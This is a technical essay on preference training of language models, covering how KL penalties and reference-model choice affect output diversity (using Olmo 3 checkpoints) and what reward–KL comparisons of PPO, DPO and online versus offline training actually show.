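A strong KL penalty does little harm if the reference model already does the task well in several ways, as SuperHF's better results when starting from an instruction-tuned model suggest. If the reference model is poor, the penalty mainly preserves variety among responses that nobody wants. A poor reference model doesn't explain the result of Kirk and colleagues, because theirs was trained on example summaries and produced varied ones.

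Training length matters because drift accumulates. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers equally often, and plain policy gradient samples one answer per update. Without a penalty, the log-odds between the answers follow a random walk whose standard deviation is roughly η√T after T updates. With a penalty, the standard deviation levels off at about √(η/β), as long as this is small, after about 2/(ηβ) updates.

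With η = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the standard deviation levels off at 0.32 after a few thousand updates, so the more common answer is typically less than one and a half times as frequent as the other. At β = 0.001, the penalty takes about 200,000 updates to have an effect. After 10,000 updates, the standard deviation is close to 1, about the same as without a penalty, and one answer often appears two or three times as often as the other. If training continues, one answer will usually replace the other almost completely. A short run can therefore make a weak penalty look sufficient because drift has not yet removed an answer.

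## Supervised fine-tuned model or pretrained base as the reference

Most reward–KL plots, including the one in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, measure KL from the SFT model. A KL of zero means that preference training has left the SFT model unchanged. It does not measure how diverse the SFT model's outputs were, because the pretrained base does not appear in the formula. If SFT has already removed most of the base's diversity, a policy can have a KL of zero and very little diversity.

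### Two distances for the same policy

To see what the KL from the SFT model leaves out, split the log-ratio between the policy and the base into two parts:

log [π(y) / π_base(y)] = log [π(y) / π_SFT(y)] + log [π_SFT(y) / π_base(y)]

Averaging over the policy's own responses gives

KL(π || π_base) = KL(π || π_SFT) + E_π[ log (π_SFT(y) / π_base(y)) ]

The last term is the average amount by which SFT raised the log-probability of the responses the policy now gives. Unlike a KL divergence, it can be negative. A policy that returns to responses SFT had made rare may be closer to the base than to the SFT model.

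Suppose the base gives four good responses equally often, and SFT changes their probabilities to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The table compares four policies that preference training might produce.

| Policy | Probabilities | Entropy | KL from SFT | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, unchanged | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Always the first response | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
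| Partial recovery | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Even spread | 0.25 each | 1.39 | 2.08 | 0 |

SFT removed 1.22 of the base's 1.39 nats of entropy. A policy that always gives the first response loses the remaining 0.17 nats, yet its KL from the SFT model is only 0.03. A policy that recovers all of the base's variety has a KL of 2.08, almost 70 times as much. Treating low KL from the SFT model as a sign of diversity would therefore rank these policies in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

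The KL penalty also discourages recovering diversity. At β = 0.1, it subtracts 0.21 from the reward for the even spread, but only 0.003 for complete collapse. If all four responses earn the same reward, the best policy is the SFT model. The even spread becomes best only if each rare response earns β log 97 ≈ 0.46 more than the common one.

Penalising text that is improbable under the reference model is useful when that text is gibberish, but the same penalty applies to a good response that SFT happened to make rare. If the base were the reference instead, the even spread would incur no penalty, and the unchanged SFT model would incur a penalty of 0.12.

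### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

How much this matters depends on how much diversity SFT removes. Karouzos and colleagues measured it on 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They tested the pretrained base, three checkpoints from the Think line, which reasons at length before answering, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. The other six are RL-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base.

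The 15 tasks include arithmetic, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions. Karouzos and colleagues usually used 500 prompts per task and drew 16 responses to each prompt at temperature 0.6. They removed the reasoning traces, so the scores cover only the final answers. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base's diversity.

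| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In Think, SFT accounts for the whole net loss, since RL regained what DPO had removed. In Instruct, 38 of the 66 points were lost before DPO began. KL measured from the SFT model cannot reflect these earlier losses. The drop from SFT to PPO that Kirk and colleagues found would be in addition to any such loss.

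Embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effectively different responses out of 16 to about 1.8. Wording often became more varied at the same time. On story prompts, Think's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

The effect of each stage varied by task. Think's SFT stage removed 45% of the base's diversity on IFEval, an instruction-following test, and 80% on XSum, a news summarisation dataset. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, Instruct lost 39 points in SFT, regained 21 in DPO and lost 37 in RL. DPO can therefore widen a distribution that SFT has narrowed, though RL undid the gain here.

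*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) also tracked diversity across training stages, in a controlled fine-tuning setup. It measured the diversity of next-token predictions and complete outputs separately and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Karouzos and colleagues cite it as attributing collapse in creative tasks to the reward stage. In Olmo 3, by contrast, SFT removed about half of the base model's diversity on story prompts in both the Think and Instruct lines, while DPO and RL together removed 7 points in Think and 13 in Instruct. So the stage at which diversity disappears seems to vary with the model and its training data.

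### Data, method and starting point

Only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the roughly 2.3 million reasoning examples in Think's SFT data. Instruct's 2.2 million examples come from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the narrow choice of teachers explains Think's larger loss of diversity, and they advise developers to draw SFT data from several models.

The two rows are harder to compare because Instruct-SFT started from Think-SFT rather than from the base. Over the Instruct model's full training path, diversity fell from 100% in the base to 38% after Think-SFT, rose to 62% after Instruct-SFT, then fell to 39% after DPO and 34% after RL.

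That is encouraging evidence that a collapsed model can recover. Supervised training on new examples doesn't penalize moving away from the previous model, whereas a KL penalty towards Think-SFT would have penalized the same recovery. But because Instruct's −38 is the result of two successive SFT runs, we don't know how the Instruct data would have affected the base. The two datasets also differ in format, since Instruct's examples contain no reasoning traces. No run in the study changes only the data or only the method, so Karouzos and colleagues say that the location of the collapse "co-varies" with data composition.

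They also tested whether the reasoning format itself narrows the answers, by making the Think models skip their reasoning. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and their scores support this for most tasks but not for summaries. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, the final Think model's embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base's 0.35. The summaries also became much worse, with their win rate against reference summaries falling from 38.2% to 12.5%, so some of the added variety may come from summaries that are bad in different ways.

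Sampling temperature affects diversity much less than SFT does. At its recommended settings, the base model's average embedding distance would have been 0.37 instead of 0.32.

Embedding distance can miss some kinds of variety, so a set of stories with a high embedding score may still have similar plots. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper, calls lexical and embedding scores surface-level. It instead examines the emotional arcs and openings of stories, and finds collapse in both even after training designed to preserve diversity.

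### Fewer errors or fewer solutions

A model's responses also become less varied when it stops making mistakes. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues computed embedding distance on six tasks with checkable answers, first for all responses and then for only the correct ones. If diversity falls as much among correct responses as among all responses, removing errors does not explain the loss.

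The table shows the change from the base to the final Instruct model. MBPP and HumanEval are sets of programming problems. The last column is the drop among correct responses divided by the drop among all responses.

| Task | All responses | Correct responses | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
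| MATH, algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

For Think, the same division gives between 65% and 95% on the first five tasks. In their text, Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat different shares of 83% on IFEval, 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. The two sets of shares differ most on MBPP, where 38% is close to the share calculated from the scores for removed errors. In both sets, most of the diversity loss on IFEval and in mathematics occurs because correct responses become less varied, while most of the loss on HumanEval occurs because wrong responses are removed.

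The HumanEval result deserves some caution. The diversity of correct responses can be computed only for problems with at least two correct responses, and a weak model has few such problems, so the base and Instruct scores cover different problems. The paper also gives two success rates for the base on HumanEval, 1.6% and 18%.

Models sometimes kept their coverage even when their answers narrowed. On GSM8K, every model solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. The base got 56% right on the first attempt, and Think got 93%. Post-training had mainly made the model more reliable at a skill the base already had.

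### RL-Zero and the KL penalty

RL-Zero retained 93% of the base's diversity without an SFT stage. It also had no KL penalty, according to Karouzos and colleagues. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists removing the KL term among its changes to GRPO, on the grounds that this allows less restricted updates and did not cause over-optimisation or unstable training.

RL that starts directly from a pretrained base can still include a KL penalty. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applies GRPO to several open base models, also without SFT, and keeps a KL term in the objective. The reference is presumably the base, since no other model precedes RL in the pipeline.

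The RL-Zero, Think and Instruct results don't isolate the effect of removing the penalty, because none has a matching run that kept it. We therefore can't conclude that removing the penalty preserved RL-Zero's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that RL without a penalty lets a policy rediscover responses that SFT and DPO had suppressed. Think's small gain in the RL stage fits that idea, but Instruct lost another 5 points in the same kind of RL.

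RL-Zero may also have kept its diversity because it changed little from the base. Its six models solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, about the same as the base. On story prompts, they kept nearly all of the base's diversity, and their stories won only about half of the comparisons with the base's.

One RL-Zero model, trained on code for longer, did improve a great deal, raising first-attempt success on HumanEval from the base's 1.6% to 66.5%. Its embedding distance over all responses was 0.44, slightly above the base's, but among correct programs it was only 0.07, below Instruct's 0.09. A measure of program structure hardly changed (0.58, against 0.59 in the base). The evidence is therefore mixed, but it shows that high diversity across all responses does not ensure variety among working solutions.

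Karouzos and colleagues did not measure KL, so we can't tell from their study how closely KL from either reference would have tracked these losses. Because the Olmo 3 checkpoints are public, others could compute both KLs and compare them with the diversity scores.

### Why the SFT model is the usual reference

If so much diversity disappears before preference training, that may be a reason to use the base as the reference, but the base answers many prompts badly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the SFT reference as encoding fluency, instruction-following and a prior over reasonable responses. A policy that moves away from the base gains these qualities and may also lose variety, and KL from the base combines both changes.

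The chain rule shows how. Sort the responses to a problem into right and wrong. For a policy that gives only right answers,

KL(π || π_base) = −log π_base(right) + KL among right answers

Suppose the base solves a problem 20% of the time, about its average success rate on the geometry problems above, and uses two methods equally often when it succeeds. A policy that is always right and still uses both methods equally has a KL of log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats from the base. If it is always right but uses only one method, the KL is log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. In both cases, 1.61 nats come from the increase in correctness, and the other 0.69 in the second case come from losing a method. A developer who saw only the total of 2.30 could not tell how much of it came from the lost method.

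Format differences can outweigh both effects. If SFT teaches a model to open every reply with a phrase that the base model uses once in a million responses, that phrase alone adds 13.8 nats to the KL from the base and nothing to the KL from the SFT model.

Penalizing KL from the base has a further drawback when the reward only slightly favors good replies, because the policy then keeps many of the base's bad ones. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the best policy at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰. If the base is right 20% of the time, that policy is wrong only 0.02% of the time, and equally good methods keep the proportions they had in the base. But a reward model might score a helpful reply only 0.2 higher than a rambling one. If the base rambles 80% of the time, the best policy at the same β still rambles in 35% of its replies.

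The base is therefore a reasonable reference when a checker clearly separates good answers from bad ones, but a poor one when small differences in a learned reward have to outweigh the base's existing tendencies. For measurement, one can use both references, estimating both KLs from the same policy samples by computing their log-probabilities under all three models. The difference between the two KLs is the last term of the identity above. On tasks with checkable answers, one can also compare the three models' distributions over methods among correct responses, which removes most of the gain in competence from the comparison.

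### References that move during training

Some recipes replace the reference model during training, which changes what the reported KL means. The argument for this is that a fixed reference eventually holds the policy back. *LAPO* (2026) argues that the policy gravitates towards the reference model, whose limitations then constrain further updates. As an alternative to the KL penalty, it averages the logits of the SFT model and a trainable model and generates text from the mixture.

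This removes the KL penalty but not the influence of the SFT model. In the example with four responses, an equally weighted average of the two models spreads probability evenly only if the trainable model prefers each rare response to the common one by 97 to 1.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long GRPO training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that had already been through SFT, with a KL coefficient of only 0.0001. The researchers argue that a KL penalty is still useful when training starts from a good SFT checkpoint, because it stabilises training and sustains entropy. But as training went on, the KL term could come to dominate the loss and shrink the policy updates. They therefore occasionally replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser, typically when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

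The first in a sequence of training runs became unstable towards its end. After a reset, the second continued with the same setup, and its validation scores kept rising. Later runs also changed the data, the reward or the number of samples per prompt, so their gains cannot be attributed to resets alone. Even in the second run, the fresh optimiser could partly explain the rise in scores.

A reset returns the measured KL to zero without changing the policy. It also changes the target of training. If a run reaches its optimum, the policy is the reference tilted by exp(r/β). Take that policy as the new reference and train to the optimum again, and the result is

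π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π₀(y) exp(2r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the original reference and π₁ the policy after the first run. After m such runs, the policy is the same as after a single run from π₀ with the coefficient β/m. The resets gradually weaken the penalty although β never changes.

The earlier case of two answers with an 80–20 preference shows what happens to the reported KL. The original reference gives each answer half the time, β is 1, and every run reaches its optimum.

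| Runs completed | Odds of the majority answer | Minority answer | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 5.9% | 0.081 | 0.469 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 1.5% | 0.024 | 0.614 |

The KL at the end of each run falls from 0.193 to 0.024, while the minority answer drops from one response in five to one in 65. Judging by these KL values alone, the policy would seem to be moving less and less. Their sum is 0.298, less than half of the true distance from the original.

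Resets also affect answers that earn equal rewards. If their odds have drifted during training, the penalty after a reset pulls towards the drifted odds rather than the original ones, so any diversity lost by chance is built into the new reference. A real run at β = 0.0001 may stop long before its optimum. The policy would then move less than in the table, but the KL would still restart from zero after each reset.

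**Moving averages.** *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces the fixed reference with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights. After each update,

new anchor weights = a · old anchor weights + (1 − a) · policy weights

where a is slightly below 1. The idea resembles the target network in deep Q-learning, a slowly updated copy of a network that makes training more stable. The paper reports a significant gain in mathematical reasoning when it combines this anchor with a new KL estimator.

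If the policy's weights change by the same amount in each update, the anchor trails them by a/(1 − a) updates, or 99 updates at a = 0.99. The KL from the anchor therefore measures how fast the policy has recently been moving. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so a policy that moves half as fast has about a quarter of the KL. If a policy collapses onto one response and then stops changing, the anchor catches up with it and the KL goes to zero.

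A moving reference can also distort a comparison between methods. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) proposes DAR, which uses a reference between the initial policy and the current one. In the paper's reward–KL plots, DAR achieves higher reward at lower KL than competing methods, but the KL plotted for DAR is itself an interpolation.

If such a measure gives equal weight to a KL of 10 nats from the initial model and a KL of 0.1 nats from a recent policy, the plot would show 5.05 nats for a policy that is 10 nats from the initial model. DAR's trained models may well be better, but showing that they lie on a higher frontier requires plotting every method against the KL from the same fixed model.

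Papers that report KL may measure it from different references, even when they use the same algorithm. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GRPO originally measured KL from a reference such as the SFT checkpoint, while iterative variants can use the current policy. Its experiments train from scratch and have no separate reference model, so they penalise KL from the snapshot that generated the latest samples. Without that penalty, GRPO's error grew during training when the reward came only at the end of a task. The penalty kept the policy close to the data it was learning from, and the original model's diversity is irrelevant to that purpose.

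## What reward–KL comparisons of PPO and DPO show

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they plotted reward against KL and found that DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO trained on the true reward. In later experiments at equal KL, training on the policy's own samples, as PPO does, did better than training on a fixed dataset, as DPO does. The two results are compatible because the first test gave DPO unusually good data and the PPO runs in that test fell short of the best possible policy.

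### The sentiment test of 2023

The task was to continue the first 2 to 8 tokens of a film review so that the review became positive. The SFT model was GPT-2 large, fine-tuned on IMDb reviews, and a separate sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. For each of 25,000 openings, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations from the SFT model and used the classifier to label the better one in each of the six possible pairs, producing 150,000 labelled pairs.

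The researchers trained DPO on these pairs directly. For PPO, they first fitted a reward model to the same pairs. They also ran PPO-GT (for "ground truth"), which used the classifier itself as the reward. One of its two implementations used a library's default settings, and the other used normalised rewards and further tuning.

The researchers trained PPO with target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, and DPO with β = 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. The sweep included 22 runs, counting those for two simpler baselines. Every 100 training steps, they measured each policy's average classifier score and its KL from the reference model over whole responses. DPO had the highest reward at every KL, and they concluded that its trade-off "strictly dominates" PPO's.

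This test is unusually clear because the reward is known. The vertical axis shows exactly what the researchers wanted the policy to achieve, so no method could look good by exploiting errors in a reward model. Short texts also take little compute to sample, so the researchers could evaluate the policies often.

The comparison with PPO-GT is better evidence about how well the PPO runs were optimised than about PPO's objective. PPO-GT trained on the reward that the plot shows, so a perfectly optimised PPO-GT policy would lie on the true frontier, and DPO could not be above it. Since DPO scored above the actual PPO-GT runs, they must have fallen short of the frontier, as PPO also did at first in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment test.

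The data also suited DPO. All pairs came from the SFT model, which was also the reference model. The labels contained no noise, so the continuation with the higher score was always preferred, even when the scores were 0.51 and 0.50. Human labels are much less consistent. When the same researchers asked people to compare summaries from DPO and PPO, two people agreed only 65% of the time.

Each setting apparently had a single run, so the plot does not show how much the results vary with the random seed. It covers one task and one model size and does not measure diversity, although Rafailov and colleagues gave preserving diversity as a reason for the KL penalty.

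*Direct Preference Optimization* also compared the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. With GPT-4 as the judge and both policies sampled at temperature 0, DPO beat human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons and PPO did so in 57%. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 comparisons. These results favour DPO on a harder task, but without KL values we can't tell whether DPO does better at the same KL or the two policies moved different distances from the reference model.

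Temperature also affects the comparison on summarization. Human judges preferred PPO's temperature-1 summaries to its temperature-0 summaries only 17% of the time, while DPO's quality depended much less on temperature. Reward–KL plots usually describe samples at temperature 1, so they may show a larger gap between two methods than a user would notice at a lower temperature.

### Online and offline training at equal KL

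PPO and DPO differ in both their loss and their data. PPO trains online, on samples from the current policy, whereas ordinary DPO trains offline, on a fixed dataset. To isolate the effect of the data, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss for online and offline training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*.

They chose identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. Write h for the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The two losses are then

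DPO: −log σ(βh)

IPO: (βh − 1)²

DPO's loss always falls as the gap h grows, while IPO's loss is lowest at a gap of 1/β and rises beyond it. Some papers scale the IPO target differently.

Like Gao and colleagues, Tang and colleagues used a large model in place of human judgement. This "gold" preference model had 11 billion parameters, and they used it to relabel four datasets of summaries and dialogues. They trained the offline policies directly on these pairs. For the online policies, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label new pairs of responses from the current policy. Both kinds of training therefore relied on the same preference labels. The policies and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters.

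The gold model scored each policy by its win rate against a fixed strong policy on 2,048 prompts. In both online and offline training, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. Its lead was largest for summaries and helpful dialogue.

Tuning doesn't easily explain the online runs' lead, because they used one fixed configuration, while the offline results pooled runs with different learning rates, values of β and training lengths. However, the online configuration came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively for summaries, one of the two tasks where the lead was largest.

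Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations.

They saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. In their original order, the pairs would have reproduced the online run. In random order, they improved little on the ordinary offline data for three of the four datasets. On the fourth, which came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, offline training came close to the online result. Only heavy shuffling hurt performance. On most tasks, it was therefore not enough for the dataset to cover the right responses, and it mattered whether the policy saw them while it was still likely to produce them.

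Offline training on responses from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, produced a policy only slightly better than the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked much better. An offline policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, so these pairs resemble its own outputs early in training.

Offline policies learned to rank 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. Online policies stayed near or below 50% but still wrote better responses, so a DPO run's accuracy on its training pairs is a poor predictor of where it falls on a reward–KL plot.

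The researchers replaced the IPO loss with supervised training on the better response of each pair. Online training kept its lead except on the Chatbot Arena data. Training on the shuffled online data now gave about the same results as online training, so the order of the data seems to matter partly because some losses lower the probability of rejected responses.

**Model size.** Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap, but only slowly.

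Gao and colleagues' warning against comparing different algorithms by KL applies less here, because both sides of the comparison use the same loss. The shared loss also limits what we can conclude from the experiment about PPO, which has a value function and a different update, and about DPO, whose loss has no target gap.

### Why β doesn't bound DPO's KL

In PPO, β limits the realised KL as long as training works. The policy starts at the reference model with a KL of zero. If training leaves the penalised objective no lower than at the start, then

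KL(π || π_ref) ≤ (reward gained since the start) / β

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL can exceed 10 nats only in a failed run. The penalised objective would then be below its starting value, which a developer can see during training.

No such bound exists for DPO. Suppose the reference model gives two responses, A and B, a probability of 49.95% each and a third response, C, 0.1%. The dataset contains only A and B, and 80% of raters prefer A. At β = 0.5, the DPO loss is lowest when A is 16 times as likely as B. It is the same for every policy with this ratio, whatever the probability of C:

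| C | A | B | DPO loss | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94.0% | 5.9% | 0.500 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 47.1% | 2.9% | 0.500 | 3.00 |
| 90% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0.500 | 5.94 |
| 99% | 0.94% | 0.06% | 0.500 | 6.79 |

If the reference model gave C a probability of one in a billion, the KL in the last row would be about 20 nats. PPO would sample C and incur the KL penalty. At β = 0.5, its best policy gives C a 90% probability only if the reward model scores C 4.2 points above A, three times the gap between A and B. A bad enough reward model could make this error, so PPO's protection depends on how the reward model scores responses outside its training data.

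*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a more extreme example of a policy that minimises the DPO loss. 10% of the time it gives the preferred response, and 90% of the time it gives a response that the reference model never produces. PPO cannot arrive at this policy, because its KL from the reference model would be infinite.

These examples show outcomes the loss permits, but training may not reach them. If every response had its own adjustable score, DPO would raise the score of A, lower that of B by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. In the table's example, the share of C would then fall to 0.05%. But if the rejected response is common, much of the probability it loses can go to responses no rater has judged. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response 1%, the rejected one 50% and all others 49%. Once DPO has multiplied the odds of the preferred response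 against the rejected one by 16, the others have 75%.

In a real model, responses also share parameters. Lowering the probability of a rejected response can lower that of a similar preferred one, and the loss still improves if the rejected response's probability falls faster. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested this with a small recurrent network that chose paths through a tree. After supervised training on three paths, the network trained on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC, a third loss of this kind, all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs at the same β spread the probability differently. A single preference is far less data than language models usually train on, but their preference datasets also cover only a tiny part of the possible responses.

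### What falling log-probabilities mean

Tang and colleagues found that the dataset's preferred responses became less likely in all their runs, most of all in the offline ones. This looks like a failure, since the loss is supposed to favour those responses. But some decline is unavoidable. If both responses in every pair come from the reference model, the average log-ratio over all of them is

E[ log (π(y) / π_ref(y)) ] = −KL(π_ref || π)

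The right side is minus the forward KL, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. If G is the average gap between preferred and rejected log-ratios, the preferred responses have an average log-ratio of G/2 − KL(π_ref || π), and the rejected ones have −G/2 − KL(π_ref || π). With a gap of 4 nats and a forward KL of 3 nats, the averages are −1 and −5.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* makes a similar argument for reference models fine-tuned on the preferred responses. It also plots win rate against the square root of the decline in the preferred responses' likelihood. The win rate of the model's summaries rose with a moderate decline and fell only when the decline was larger.

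The log-ratios recorded during DPO training can give a rough estimate of the forward KL if the preference pairs resemble the reference model's own samples, but they don't estimate the reverse KL, which is the horizontal axis of a reward–KL plot.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes that the same mechanism causes the gap between online and offline training. It hypothesises that offline methods regularise the policy inappropriately because they use only data from other policies. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to produce, but it cannot add responses that the dataset lacks.

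*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared DPO with online GRPO by training models to produce audio settings in a fixed format, with β varied from 0 to 1. At low β, the DPO models often broke the format on unfamiliar test prompts. The GRPO models kept to it because each format error in their own samples received a reward of −1 during training. This fits the explanation above, although the explicit penalty for format errors also gave GRPO an advantage. The experiment measured format success instead of reward at a given KL, so it doesn't place either method on a frontier.

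### Overoptimisation in direct methods

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that quality declined slightly late in their DPO dialogue training and asked whether overoptimisation was the cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* examined this by training Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. The training data were 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with those in the dataset.

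Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased for all three losses. At small β, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. After that, KL kept rising while quality declined. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, but noise alone is unlikely to produce the same shape across so many settings.

The realised KL depended on more than β. IPO ended at lower KLs than DPO for the same β and overoptimised less, which the gradients help to explain. DPO weights each pair by σ(−βh), where h is the pair's gap in nats. The weight starts at 0.5 and, at β = 0.1, is still 0.27 when the gap is 10 nats, so DPO keeps widening the gap. IPO has reached its target by then and stops. With noise-free labels, as in the sentiment test, DPO's loss has no finite minimum, so it keeps widening the gap until training ends or the model can widen it no further.

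At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KLs than the larger models and had lower win rates. It also overoptimised almost immediately. A β that works for one model can therefore push another well past the KL at which its win rate peaks.

A quadratic curve in √KL, the shape of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, fitted these win rates about as well as the group's PPO formula did. The data therefore don't show that DPO's overoptimisation follows the PPO pattern rather than the best-of-n one.

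Some of the exploitation involved length. Log-ratios depended more strongly on response length in smaller models and in models with a smaller KL budget. A length penalty changed the frontier but did not prevent overoptimisation, and at low KL the penalised model did worse than the unpenalised one. Neither the DPO loss nor accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate, which agrees with the results of Tang and colleagues. A developer therefore has to sample from the checkpoints and judge the responses to find the peak.

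### Coverage conditions for offline training

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) analyzes preference training in terms of data coverage, which is how much probability the data source gives to the responses a trained policy might produce. A short calculation shows why offline training needs more coverage than online training.

Let μ be the distribution that the dataset's responses come from. Suppose that a learned reward, whether from a reward model or from DPO's log-ratios, has a root-mean-square error of ε on responses from μ. If no response is more than C times as likely under the policy as under μ, then

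average error under the policy ≤ ε√C

With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, the error in the policy's average reward is at most 0.5.

The DPO loss doesn't limit how far the policy moves, so a guarantee for offline training has to hold for every possible policy. This requires global coverage, meaning that every possible response must have a reasonable probability under μ. No realistic dataset achieves this for long texts.

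An online method with a KL penalty needs only local coverage, meaning coverage of the policies it can reach. If μ is the reference model and learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy makes no response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference model does, so C is e^(1/β). The error can grow by a factor of up to 1.6 at β = 1, where C is 2.7, and up to 148 at β = 0.1, where C is about 22,000. Local coverage is a much weaker condition than global coverage, but at commonly used values of β the resulting guarantee is too loose to be informative about PPO either.

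If the data were unlimited and covered every response, DPO and PPO would have the same best policy and no gap would remain. Tang and colleagues point out that theory often assumes this full coverage and predicts that offline training should improve on the policy that produced the data. But the offline policies they trained on data from the strong online policy were far worse than that online policy. They suspect the prediction failed because coverage was incomplete. Since the shuffled online data rarely closed the gap, coverage probably explains only part of the online advantage.

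### Two online algorithms with nearly the same frontier

If online sampling is the main reason for the difference, two online algorithms with different losses should have similar frontiers. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* provides a small test of this. Its algorithm, KLQ, trains on the policy's own samples like PPO but replaces the policy update with a prediction task. For the text so far, s, and the next token, a, it predicts the future penalised reward as

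Q(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] + V(s)

where V(s) is the predicted value of the text so far. This is DPO's link between reward and log-ratio, applied to single tokens. KLQ minimises the squared error of the prediction. Because the policy is part of the formula, better predictions change the policy directly.

KLQ and PPO reached very similar reward-model scores at the same KL across several values of β, both on Reddit summaries and on helpful and harmless dialogue. Each run used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 75,000 sampled responses. KLQ used default settings that others had chosen for PPO, so tuning might improve it.

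GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, nevertheless preferred KLQ's responses at every β tested. This is weak evidence, because the comparison used only 32 prompts per dataset, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points for a win rate near 50%. It also used the same prompts at every β, so the agreement across β values is not independent confirmation. If the preference is real, two policies with the same reward and KL can differ in aspects of quality that the reward model doesn't measure.

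### Who leads, at what KL and under which reward

| Comparison | Score | KL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues: DPO and PPO | True sentiment reward | PPO targets of 3 to 12 nats | DPO leads at every KL |
| Tang and colleagues: online and offline IPO | Win rate judged by a gold model | Range up to and beyond the peak | Online generally leads at equal KL and has the higher peak |
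| *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*: KLQ and PPO | Learned reward model | Final KLs at several values of β | No clear leader |

DPO dominates PPO in the 2023 sentiment runs. These runs show that DPO can gain a lot of reward for little KL when the pairs come from the reference model and the labels are reliable. They don't show that DPO would keep its lead with human labels, older datasets or a better-tuned PPO. They also don't show that PPO's frontier is inherently lower, since a perfectly optimised PPO could not have a lower frontier than DPO. Tang and colleagues say that *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* focuses on improving the implementation of PPO, and they list it among several papers that also found on-policy sampling important.

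The advantage of online training has broader support, since it appeared on four datasets, under two losses and at several model sizes. It was measured with a gold preference model that neither method trained on directly, so it is more informative than a lead on the training reward. But the strongest evidence comes from models from 2024 or earlier with at most 11 billion parameters.

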